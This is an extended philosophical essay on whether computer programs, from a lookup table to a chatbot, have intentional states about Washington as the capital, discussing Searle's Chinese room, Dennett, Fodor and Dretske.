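A road sign that reads "Washington 40" has derived intentionality, but a thermostat is harder to classify because it does something. In older models, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and starts the heating. Saying that the thermostat "thinks the room is too cold" is as-if talk, like the remark about the lawn, while the numbers on its dial have derived intentionality. Joseph Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken.

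The digits on a pocket calculator also have derived intentionality, but their connection with numbers isn't arbitrary. In *Semantic Engines* (1981), Haugeland imagines a machine that prints nonsensical-looking strings of ordinary digits and signs. Its fifteen symbols could stand for the usual digits and operations in more than a trillion ways. He shows one assignment that turns the sample lines into falsehoods and another that turns them into true equations, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Nothing about the symbols themselves supports one interpretation over another, but the successful one lets people learn about numbers from the machine and use what they know about numbers to predict its next symbol. Similarly, someone who had never seen our numerals could work out from a calculator's behaviour that it does arithmetic.

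Nobody could discover that the lookup program is about capitals by examining how it works, because it would work the same way if the table were about rivers. Its sentence about Washington has only the derived intentionality that the programmer gave it. On Searle's account, "The program knows its capitals" is as-if talk, however natural it sounds. The two descriptions are compatible because "derived" applies to the sentence and "as-if" applies to the machine.

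### Does it matter that the computer picks the answer?

The reader of an almanac has to find the right line, whereas a computer finds it for the user. Dennett and Haugeland don't think this difference would impress most people, because a computerised encyclopedia would still seem to be a tool, with no goals except the artificial one of answering our questions. A textbook chapter, *Syntax, Semantics, and Intentionality*, presents the sceptic's view that a computer only carries people's meaning, as paper does, though in a more complicated way. If Jane writes in a letter that Tom is sprinkling salt on his French fries, the paper only carries her meaning to the reader.

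Suppose the publisher fits the almanac with a button for each country and a spring that opens the book at the right page. Pressing "United States" brings up the sentence about Washington. The book selects its answer in much the same way as the lookup program does, but it still believes nothing. So (3) still fails if we add selection to it.

Selecting the sentence does make it a reply to somebody. Haugeland observes that if we ask a machine for the capital of Illinois, "Springfield" and "I don't know" are sensible replies. Even "Chicago" makes more sense than an irrelevant truth, because it is the right kind of answer. The lookup program replies sensibly to the questions in its table, but only because the programmer paired them with sensible replies.

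It may matter more whether the machine picks an answer because of what the answer means. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that if a machine's symbols have only the meaning we give them, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with them. This describes the lookup program, which would run the same way on gibberish. The database program differs in that other answers depend on its record about Washington, but this doesn't show that the record means anything to the program.

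### Meaning for the computer itself

In 2013, Powers argued that computers could in principle have intentional states of their own. He distinguishes external from internal intentional states. External ones include sentences, maps, error messages on a screen and even tools. A shovel is "about" the human hand, in a broad sense, because its designer had to take the hand into account. Internal intentional states are inside the thing that acts, and they cause its behaviour by being its reasons for acting. Philosophers have usually thought that only minds have them, but Powers thinks they could also emerge from the states of a future computer's hardware and software, without being identical to those states, as human reasons emerge from the brain.

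This distinction concerns what a state does and where it is, whereas the distinction between original and derived intentionality concerns where a state's meaning came from. A state could therefore get its meaning from outside the computer and still be internal. Powers compares a programmed computer to a child, whose parents supply its DNA and much of its upbringing, but who grows up to act for its own reasons. If he is right, the fact that a programmer wrote the rules doesn't by itself show that the computer's states have meaning only for the programmer.

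Powers then takes up the objection that people have direct access to what their own thoughts mean, while a computer's states mean something only to us. He says he can think of no evidence that could show that a computer's inner states mean nothing to it. We can't observe another person's reasons either, and have to rely on speech, writing and other outward signs. A brain scan might help explain someone's strange behaviour, but it would show brain activity, not the person's reasons. So anyone who insists on finding meaning by looking inside a computer sets a standard that people wouldn't meet.

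Powers is right about the double standard, but a lack of evidence against a claim isn't evidence for it. Nothing proves that a thermostat's bent strip means nothing to the thermostat, either. We also have more evidence about other people than Powers suggests. Each of us knows from our own case that a human being can have beliefs, and other people have brains and histories similar to ours, while a computer lacks most of this similarity.

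In the case of the lookup program, there is even some evidence of the kind Powers couldn't think of. An internal state, in his sense, has to cause behaviour by being a reason for it. If the teacher came to believe that New York was the capital, she might book a school trip to the wrong city. But the row about Washington only supplies characters for the screen, and gives the lookup program no reason to do anything. The argument is stronger for the chatbot, because nobody has an equally complete explanation of why it prints what it does, but even there it supports leaving the question open rather than answering yes.

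### The drinks machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, accepts that a computer's intentionality is derived but argues that ours is derived too. He starts with the coin detector in an American drinks machine. When it accepts a quarter, it enters a physical state that we might describe as meaning "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state. Dennett says this counts as an error only because the designers, owners and users want the machine to detect quarters, since physically it is just as much a detector of quarters-or-discs.

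Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same blanks as US quarters, and standard machines can't distinguish them. Once the machine is used to accept quarter-balboas, the same physical state means "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter is an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that the first quarter-balboa is correctly detected if, say, the owner of the local soft-drink franchise chose the machine to accept these coins. If the machine arrived by accident, he thinks its state on that first occasion means nothing, although people might soon put it to use.

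The same could happen to the lookup program. A row that answers "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Atlanta" is correct in an American school. If a travel agency in Tbilisi installs the program to answer questions about the country, the row is wrong, though its text has not changed.

Searle, Dretske and others who believe in original intentionality can accept all this, because they already think that machines have only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose someone takes Jones to a planet where a different species looks just like horses, and he sees one. Believers in original intentionality would say that he either mistakes it for a horse or correctly recognises it as one of the local animals, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which he does, as with the detector's first balboa.

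Dennett supports this with a story about someone who wants to see the 25th century and builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule they will sleep in until 2401. The robot must find energy, anticipate danger and decide when to cooperate with other robots. It can report on its inner states, and it may take up long projects its owner would have hated. If everything an artifact means is derived from its designer's purposes, the robot has no original intentionality. Dennett thinks we are in the same position. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, and concludes that our intentionality is derived from the process that designed us. On this view, a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

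### Does natural selection have any meaning to lend?

The person who painted "Washington 40" on the road sign thought that Washington was forty miles away, and the sign expresses that thought. Natural selection has no thoughts, so it is hard to see how we could have borrowed our meanings from it.

Dennett sees the difficulty and asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He grants that genes can't represent anything and that natural selection involves no representation, but he says selection still responds to reasons. Hearts spread because they were good at circulating blood, not because of their rhythm. He thinks this is enough to give organs functions and inner states meanings. If any intentionality deserves to be called original, he says, it is that of natural selection, and he is pleased that the chain of derivation ends in something mindless. In a later reply to critics,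 he maintains that explanations based on adaptation and those based on beliefs and desires are continuous and follow a single set of principles.

A critic can answer that only something that has meaning can lend it. If natural selection has none, it produced the first creatures' thoughts the way it produced lungs, without lending them meaning. Human thought would then have a source outside us, but its meaning wouldn't be derived the way a road sign's is.

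Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, agrees that selection has no plan, but doesn't think this difference alone defeats Dennett. Dennett needs only that selection explains our intentionality in the same way as a programmer's design explains a computer's. Nanay argues that selection doesn't explain it in that way. He gives the example of his shirt, which is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, though its colour isn't *derived* from that. A programmer's design does more than contribute to an explanation, because it is sufficient to explain the program's function.

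Nanay adds that selection may not explain the traits of individual creatures at all. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates creatures. If an animal inherits a useful trait from its mother, the death of an uncle who lacked the trait doesn't explain why the animal has it. Karen Neander and others reply that selection over many generations does help to explain such traits. Nanay treats the dispute as unresolved.

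Nanay's other objection is that Dennett can't get from "selection favoured hearts that pumped blood" to "this heart is for pumping blood" without saying what makes something a heart. Defining hearts by their function would be circular. Shape can't define them, because fish and crocodile hearts differ in shape and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent can't either, because it would put an eagle's wing in the same category as an ancient amphibian's foreleg. This objection may prove too much, since it also threatens the ordinary view that hearts are for pumping because selection favoured hearts that pumped. The shirt example makes a simpler and better point, that causing something to have a property doesn't always mean lending it that property.

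Even if Dennett is wrong to call human meaning derived, he could be right that it is sometimes indeterminate. In an example that doesn't depend on evolution, he imagines a tribe with a word for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. If its members apply the same word to acetylene, a related gas, he thinks that nothing may settle whether they are making a mistake.

If our thoughts have original intentionality because a mindless process produced them, as the reply about lending holds, then a trained network might have it too, because the algorithm that adjusts a chatbot's weights has no thoughts about Washington to lend. The chatbot's meaning might still be borrowed from the writers of its training text, who did have such thoughts. But a child also learns the name of the capital from other people's sentences, and ends up with a belief of its own. The lookup program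 is a much clearer case of borrowing, because the programmer thought of the answer and typed it in.

### Language models and the distinction in 2026

Keshet (2026) denies that language models have any intrinsic intentionality. He argues that training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so the model learns statistical patterns in language instead of what sentences mean or when they are true. A model trained only on text can relate its tokens only to other tokens, and he cites studies suggesting that models with access to images or sound still rely mainly on text. He also denies that picking one of the likely tokens at random amounts to choosing what to say. A model might produce a statement that people ought to keep promises and later a defense of breaking them, without regarding itself as bound by either.

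However, a process can produce something other than what it rewards. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, not truth, yet it produced animals with true beliefs about where to find water. Keshet adds that there is no evidence that a model's states mean anything to the model, while Powers remarks that there is no evidence that a computer's states mean nothing to it. Both claims could be true, which would leave the question open.

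*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also argues that the meaning in a conversation with a language model comes entirely from the human, because models lack something needed to take part in a language game. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It discusses the philosopher Grindrod, who argues that a model's words have intentionality because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that even if this is correct, it leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model. The almanac in (3) shows the same gap.

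Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for brains and machines alike. The proposal starts from a measure of how much a system can do for its size:

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

Here $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs that the system $S$ can produce, and $C(S)$ is the length of a complete description of the system. For a lookup table with $m$ rows of $b$ bits each, the measure is $\log_2 m / (mb)$, which shrinks as the table grows. With 800 bits per row, a table of 200 rows scores about 0.00005, and one of 2,000 rows about 0.000007. A short procedure for multiplying numbers of any length stays the same size, so its score rises without limit as the number of products it can work out increases. Choi describes the procedure as knowing and the table as merely memorising.

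Choi then identifies intentionality with having a finite structure of this second sort, which produces correct and independent outputs across a whole domain, whether it is in silicon or living tissue. Choi thinks current language models have such structures, because people can recognise them from the models' outputs. The theory gives the expected result for the lookup program, but capitals are an awkward example for it. No short rule generates their names, so a person or program has to store them more or less one by one. Yet a child who has learned the list by heart still believes that Washington is the capital of the United States.

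Choi also sets aside how a system came to have its structure, whether through a programmer, training or evolution. He describes his account as a competing framework, not a refutation of Searle on his own terms. But the distinction between original and derived intentionality is about where meaning comes from, so an account that sets origin aside doesn't address the point in dispute. And if all intentionality consists in having a structure that generates answers, the road sign has no intentionality. We would then need another explanation of why "Washington 40" is about Washington, and the obvious one is that somebody painted it to tell drivers the distance.

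## Searle's argument against question-answering programs

Searle's best-known argument about computers began with programs that answered questions about short stories. The AI researcher Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote these programs in the 1970s. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives two sample stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In the other, the hamburger pleases him and he leaves a large tip. Neither story mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader would say that he didn't in the first and did in the second, and Schank's programs gave the same answers.

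They could do this because they contained *scripts*, which are stored outlines of what usually happens in a setting such as a restaurant, where a customer orders, eats, pays and leaves. The program matched the story against a script and used the script to fill the gaps. The database program does something similar on a much smaller scale when it infers that Washington is in the United States.

Searle attributes two claims to supporters of what he calls *strong AI*: that the machine literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand stories. He says in a note that he isn't attributing these claims to Schank himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank did write in 1978 that the program SAM understood stories about subjects it had knowledge of, but he explained that he meant only that it could build a chain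 of causally linked representations of the events. A program could do that without knowing what a hamburger is. By 2015, Schank held that no computer could understand what people told it.

Searle uses "understand" in its ordinary sense. He says that he understands English well, French less well, German still less, and Chinese not at all, and that a computer's understanding is like his understanding of Chinese. Since he takes understanding to involve intentional states, his argument bears directly on (4), the claim that the computer is in an intentional state.

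### The room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. In his version, he receives a script, a story and some questions, all in Chinese, without knowing what any of them are. In a simpler version with no story, someone slips a piece of paper under the door with the question "What is the capital of the United States?" written in Chinese. Searle finds the shapes in the rule book, follows the instructions, and copies out a row of characters that includes 华盛顿, the Chinese name for Washington. He doesn't know that the paper contained a question or that these three shapes are a name, and he isn't even sure whether the writing is Chinese or Japanese.

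Then someone slips Searle the same question in English, and he writes "Washington, D.C." because he knows it is the capital. To the people outside, the two answers are equally good. But Searle says he understood only the English question, and that a computer running the Chinese program has nothing more than he had when he answered the Chinese one.

The rule book would differ for each of the three programs. For the lookup program, it would be a few pages of paired rows of characters. For the database program, it would also need rules for splitting a row into pieces and searching drawers of records. For the chatbot, it would consist almost entirely of arithmetic. A model that uses 100 billion weights for every token needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. He holds that such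 details don't matter, because a person could in principle follow any program without understanding what the symbols mean.

### The argument in premises

In 1984, Searle set out the argument in roughly this form:

- (A) Programs are purely formal.
- (B) Minds have contents.
- (C) Formal operations are not by themselves sufficient for contents.
- (D) So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

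"Formal" means that the program handles symbols only by their shapes, as the lookup program obviously does. (B) is hard to deny, because beliefs have contents. Searle supports (C) with the room, where the man carries out all the formal operations without knowing what the characters are about.

The philosopher David Chalmers parodies this argument with one about cakes: recipes are formal, form isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The parody works because following a recipe is a physical process, whereas the recipe is only text. Running a program is also a physical process, in which some voltages cause others, so (A) is true of the program as written but not of the machine that runs it.

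Searle answers that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to use as a computer. Any causal powers that only some of these have can't be due to the program. Besides, the man in the room follows the rule book rather than merely owning it, which is like baking the cake, and he still doesn't understand. The parody therefore shows that (C) has to be about carrying out formal operations, not just writing them down. Read that way, (C) doesn't follow from the meaning of "formal" and has to be supported by examples such as the room.

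### One table, two subjects

Searle's Chinese room argument relies on what a person inside the room would notice about himself. Jerry Fodor made a related point in 1978 with an example that has nobody inside, suggested to him by the philosopher Georges Rey. In the version Rapaport (2015) gives in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, one computer simulates the Six-Day War and another a game of chess, yet both go through exactly the same internal steps. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes Fodor's paper as an attack on AI in general and on procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics explains the meaning of an expression by the procedures that a computer carries out with it. If one procedure can serve for both a war and a chess game, the procedure alone can't determine which of them the machine's symbols are about.

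The same is true of a table of capitals. Suppose the database program stores numbers instead of names, so that 42 stands for Washington and 17 for the United States. A football league could use the same records to keep track of its captains:

| In the machine | Read as geography | Read as football |
|---|---|---|
| R(42, 17) | Washington is the capital of the United States | Ana is the captain of the Reds |
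| R(58, 23) | Paris is the capital of France | Ben is the captain of the Blues |
| If R(x, y), then S(x, y) | The capital of a country is in that country | The captain of a team plays for that team |
| S(42, 17) | Washington is in the United States | Ana plays for the Reds |

Both readings make every record true and the program's inference a good one. Someone who saw only the left-hand column could not tell which subject the program was for. English words appear only at the end, when the program replaces 42 with the letters of "Washington, D.C." But the program handles those letters as shapes too, and the league's secretary could use them as a code name for Ana.

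One of Rapaport's real examples is a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, with a few changes, also solves Sudoku puzzles. In another, from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, two computers run the same short program for finding the largest number that divides two others. Given "115" and "20", the program prints "5", which is right in base 10. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose largest common divisor is 1, so a machine using base 13 would be wrong if it went through the same steps.

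Fodor's example only partly supports (C). It shows that the program's steps don't determine what the records are about, but the records could still be about something. Rapaport repeats an anecdote in which the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure and thought they were talking about lattices, a topic in mathematics. He told them the solution in terms of lattices, and they understood it in terms of chemistry. The same reasoning fitted both subjects, but the chemists were presumably still thinking about molecules.

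A second reading becomes harder to find as the program's stock of facts grows. If the database also had records of populations, rivers and distances, the football league would need something to match each of them. The chatbot can answer questions about so many subjects that it is hard to imagine a second reading that would seem natural. But Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* that one can always construct a second reading, however strange, without changing which sentences of a language are true. This applies to people's sentences too, so if "Washington" refers to the city when people say it, something besides the pattern of their sentences must make it do so.

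Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues that even the program exists only relative to an observer. Physics describes voltages, not symbols, so somebody has to decide to treat the voltages as symbols. He says that, by the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. Critics reply that a wall lacks the right causal organisation. If the user had asked about France, the computer would have printed "Paris", but the pattern in the wall wouldn't have changed to suit the question. Searle thinks a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he maintains that somebody would still have to assign the symbols. He presents this as separate from the Chinese room argument, which assumes that the computer is running a program.

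### Would more knowledge help?

The computer scientist Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, argues that enough knowledge about a domain would give a program what Searle says it lacks. He accepts that an ordinary computer multiplies 7 by 9 without knowing that it is multiplying numbers. But he describes an imaginary program, COUNT, with a large network of linked records about numbers, operations such as counting and comparing, and the difference between a numeral and a quantity. COUNT would also record its own past actions, such as the last time it counted to a hundred. It could answer questions in English about how to tell even numbers from odd ones, or about what it thinks of the number 63.

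Dyer says that researchers have already built prototypes of this kind for other subjects, including stories. He expects that people would be less and less inclined to say that COUNT didn't know what it was doing as its concepts came closer to a person's. If knowing that one knows something requires more than having records that refer to other records, he thinks it is up to Searle's side to say what else it requires.

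A COUNT for capitals would be a much larger database program. It might record that a capital is usually the seat of government, that Bonn was once the capital of West Germany, and that a user asked about Washington yesterday. Dyer's reply doesn't help the case for the lookup program, because that program can store new knowledge only as more rows. The chatbot can already answer most of the questions Dyer would ask, although nobody wrote its records.

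Numbers may be an unusually favourable choice of subject. What matters about 7 is how it relates to other numbers, and a program can capture many of those relations. Nobody needs to have encountered 7 the way people encounter a city. Washington is different, because it is a particular place on the Potomac, and another city could in principle have the same relations to everything in the program's records. So, at least for capitals, the extra ingredient Dyer asks about may be something ordinary, namely some connection to the city itself.

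### The system and the man

Defenders of the *systems reply*, which Searle calls perhaps the most common reply, accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. They argue that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands. One defender, Dyer, points out that no capacitor or transistor is a radio, although together they make one.

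Dyer also imagines replacing the parts of an adding circuit with thousands of people on a football field. A raised hand is a 1 and a lowered hand is a 0, and each person follows a simple rule about when to raise a hand. Nobody on the field knows afterwards what they were doing, but Dyer says the field has added two numbers. In a very similar Russian short story from 1961, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to each other for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The story's protagonist concludes, unlike Dyer, that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

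Searle agrees with the story. He argues that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, so we have no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. But a simulation of addition does seem to add, at least in the sense that it gets the sum. Dretske denied even this, saying that people do the adding and use the machine as a tool. The crowds don't settle whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, which is the question Searle's argument depends on.

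Searle's main answer to the systems reply is to have the man memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him. This doesn't follow. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve equations in order to catch a cricket ball, although we couldn't solve them ourselves. If somebody asks the man in English what the last question was about, he will say that he has no idea, but if they ask in Chinese, he will write, without understanding his answer, that it was about the capital of the United States. Dyer thinks two minds could share one brain in such a case, each ignorant of what the other knows.

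Dyer also turns the story around by imagining that scientists discover a tiny creature controlling all our neurons. It follows a big book of instructions without any idea of what it is doing. We wouldn't conclude that we had never understood English. So the ignorance of whoever carries out the steps doesn't prove that there is no understanding.

Searle replies that the two supposed minds aren't remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He complains that defenders of the systems reply insist, without argument, that the system must understand. This complaint is fair up to a point. The reply shows that there could be understanding that the man doesn't share, but it gives no positive reason to think there is any.

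The systems reply gives the lookup program almost no support, since the system is just the man and a few pages of paired characters. The database program is a better candidate because it has parts that do different jobs, but Schank's programs had those too, and the football reading would fit the whole system as well as any part. The reply helps the chatbot most. If the man worked through its calculations, the Chinese answers could draw on knowledge he doesn't have and give reasons he has never considered, so it would be natural to ask whose reasons they were.

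A chatbot's output about its own understanding is much weaker evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT answered that it understood English words and, a few minutes later, that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The first answer is what a helpful assistant would say, and the second matches many philosophy texts. A model trained on text could print either one, whether or not it understood anything.

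### Robots and simulated brains

Others accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. In their *robot reply*, the computer controls a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle responds by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about hamburgers. He also points out that people who make this reply concede that thinking isn't just manipulating symbols.

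In his 1980 response to Searle, Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having its beliefs. But he argued that Searle had ruled out only one kind of link between symbols and the world, a little man with a rule book. Fodor thought a computer with the right link could have beliefs, though he admitted that nobody yet knew what that link was.

None of the three programs has a camera, and adding one wouldn't help the lookup program, because its row about Washington would stay the same whatever the camera recorded. The database program could gain more if it checked official announcements and updated its record whenever a country moved its capital. The record would then depend on which city was the capital, without a programmer having to retype it. Seeing matters less for capitals than for hamburgers, because being a capital is a legal status that doesn't show up in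 a photograph, and most people who believe that Washington is the capital learned it from someone else's words. The chatbot's training text also came from people who had dealings with the city, or with others who had. If an indirect connection is good enough, the chatbot may already have what the robot reply requires.

The *brain-simulator reply* imagines a program that copies each neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who hears the question and answers "Washington". According to the reply, if the computer doesn't understand Chinese, it seems that the speaker doesn't either. Searle responds by imagining that the man in the Chinese room opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces only the pattern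 of the firings and not the brain's power to produce intentional states.

This answer has less support than his original story, in which he could say from his own point of view that he didn't understand. Now the man only operates water pipes, and Searle has to rely on our sense that pipes can't understand anything. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made this harder to accept by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons, one by one, with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Whenever someone asks for the capital of the United States, the patient will still say "Washington". On Searle's view, as Pylyshyn presents it, the patient would at some point stop meaning anything by the word, and nobody would notice. This isn't impossible, but it is hard to say when or why it would happen.

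The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that we should trust our intuitions about such cases. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet is actually moving far too slowly to produce visible light. Steven Pinker similarly objects that the Chinese room is too slow, an objection that would be much stronger against a room that takes 6,000 years per token. But the philosopher Tim Maudlin doesn't think that being slow stops a system from thinking, and it is hard to see why a man who couldn't learn Chinese from a slow rule book would learn it from a quick one.

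The brain-simulator reply doesn't help show that the lookup and database programs understand, because they don't work like brains at all. The chatbot is loosely brain-like, but it is trained to fit text, not the firings in anyone's head, so it gets no support from the claim that an exact copy of a brain's activity would understand. It may get some from the weaker claim that a brain-like network could understand. The Churchlands and Andy Clark agreed with Searle about rule-following programs like Schank's but thought he was wrong about brain-like networks. Searle replied to the Churchlands by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers who together do the work of such a network. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the whole group would understand a word of Chinese. This example raises the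 same question as the systems reply, which is whether a whole system can understand Chinese when no person in it does.

### What a program leaves out

Searle denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He says that people are machines that think, and that an artificial machine could think too if it duplicated the relevant causes. He even allows that a digital computer could think, because a brain can count as one under some description.

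Searle thinks that intentionality depends on the brain's biology, as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of leaves, but the Chinese room argument doesn't establish this. In a 1990 version, he adds the premise that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. The conclusion requires only the power to produce a mind, and Searle grants that Martians might have that power with brains made of something else. He considers it an empirical question whether silicon could have it.

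A real computer is more than its program. The one that prints the sentence about Washington was built and programmed or trained in a particular way, and it may have sensors or an internet connection. In Fodor's example, two machines go through the same internal steps, but facts like these could make one about a war and the other about chess. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, but his theory bases meaning on a state's history, so it seems to allow intentional states in machines that acquire the right history by learning. If Searle's argument is sound, it shows that the program alone is not enough for an intentional state, but not that a computer with the right history or connections lacks one.

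## Does the stored record represent Washington?

If a computer's history and connections matter, they should make a difference to what it stores about the capital. Stillings, Weisler and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Science*, picture a man called John next to several things that represent him, including his name tag, a painting, a friend's thought about him and a magnetic record of his name in a computer. These things share no physical feature that could explain why they all represent John. People use the magnetic record to stand for him, but that gives it only derived intentionality, like a road sign's.

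Some philosophers have looked for facts that would make an inner state be about something even if nobody interpreted it. They try to describe these facts without mentioning meanings or intentions, because those are also about things and using them would make the explanation circular. The main candidates are facts about what causes a state and what the state is for.

Any such account has to allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen, whose spots mean that she has measles. If she doesn't have measles, the spots never meant that she did, but somebody can still believe that she has it. A record that represents Washington as the capital has to be more like the belief than like the spots, so a good test is whether a record that names the wrong city misrepresents the capital.

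### A table from 1799

The federal government moved from Philadelphia to Washington in 1800. Suppose a clerk drew up a table of capitals in 1799, with "Philadelphia" next to "United States", and people were still using it in 1801. Anyone who relied on it to address a petition to Congress would certainly have been misled into choosing the wrong city, but it is less clear whether the entry itself was mistaken.

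All three programs could be in the same position. The lookup program could contain the clerk's table, the database program could have the record `capital_of(Philadelphia, United_States)`, which nobody has edited since 1799, and the chatbot could have learned only from text printed before 1800. The example depends only on the information being out of date, not on computers having existed then.

The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever always causes states of its kind. The clerk wrote the row because Philadelphia was the capital. But suppose that in 1801 a second clerk copies the same row from an old almanac. Such rows now have two kinds of cause, so on this theory they represent that Philadelphia is the capital *or* that an old almanac lists it as the capital. The almanac does list it, so the second clerk's row is true. Every other source of error would add another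 alternative in the same way, so no row could ever be false. Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem* because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

Even the first clerk's row raises the problem. A fact about 1799 caused the row, so it might represent only that Philadelphia is or has been the capital, which would stay true forever.

One could try to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as when the clerk is careful and has up-to-date sources. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain why a state keeps the same meaning when conditions are bad. The row might mean "Philadelphia is the capital" when the clerk is careful and "Philadelphia is in some almanac" when he isn't.

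### Dretske: what the record is supposed to indicate

Fred Dretske, who denied that adding machines really add, began his own account with a strict notion of indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an event $R$ indicates a state of affairs $C$ if and only if

$$C \text{ obtains and } P(C \mid R) = 1,$$

provided that certain background conditions hold. In 1799, if the clerk was careful, the row indicated that Philadelphia was the capital. By 1801 it no longer did, because nothing can indicate what isn't so.

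Dretske therefore defined representation differently, saying that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. If the row has the function of indicating the present capital, it is false in 1801 because it fails to perform that function.

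This solves the disjunction problem only if the function is definite, and Dretske saw that it might not be. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they are working perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The same doubt applies to the clerk's row. It indicated the capital by way of the latest government notice to reach the clerk, so perhaps its function was only to indicate which city that notice named. In that case, the row was still correct in 1801 if no later notice had arrived.

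Dretske replied that a creature can represent the more distant thing if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because there is then no fixed list of nearer causes for the state to be about. Critics dispute whether this works, and it doesn't help the lookup and database programs anyway, because they don't learn. The chatbot's training text included the name of the capital in many different contexts, which is closer to what Dretske had in mind, but the chatbot learns no new ways to detect the city once its weights are fixed.

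The row also got its function from the clerk, who wanted it to tell people where the government was. Dretske's account can therefore explain how the row is false, but not how it could be about Philadelphia independently of people's intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of original intentionality would be circular if the functions it relied on depended on somebody's purposes. Dretske looked to evolution and learning for functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. Of the three programs, only the chatbot has anything similar.

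### Fodor: which causes depend on which

Fodor tried to do without functions. His idea was that foxes sometimes make people think of dogs, but only because dogs make people think of dogs. On his theory, a symbol "X" means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs do, and the reverse isn't true.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question and isn't just a matter of history.

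The second condition, *asymmetric dependence*, is meant to solve the disjunction problem. Foxes would stop producing dog-thoughts if dogs did, but dogs would continue to produce them even if foxes stopped. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate earlier, but whose salivating doesn't mean food the way a thought does.

The theory applies most naturally to the parts of the record. If `Philadelphia` means the city and `capital_of` means being the capital now, the whole record is false in 1801. It is hard to show, though, that the parts meet Fodor's conditions.

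When a user asks for the capital, the database program retrieves the symbol `Philadelphia`. On Fodor's account, the question should be able to bring up the symbol only because the city can. But if the city lost all power to affect the program tonight, the question would still bring up the symbol tomorrow. The record depends on Philadelphia only historically, and the third condition rules out that kind of dependence. The lookup program and the chatbot with fixed weights seem to fail in the same way. A person who has never visited the city is different, because news of it can still reach her and change her mind.

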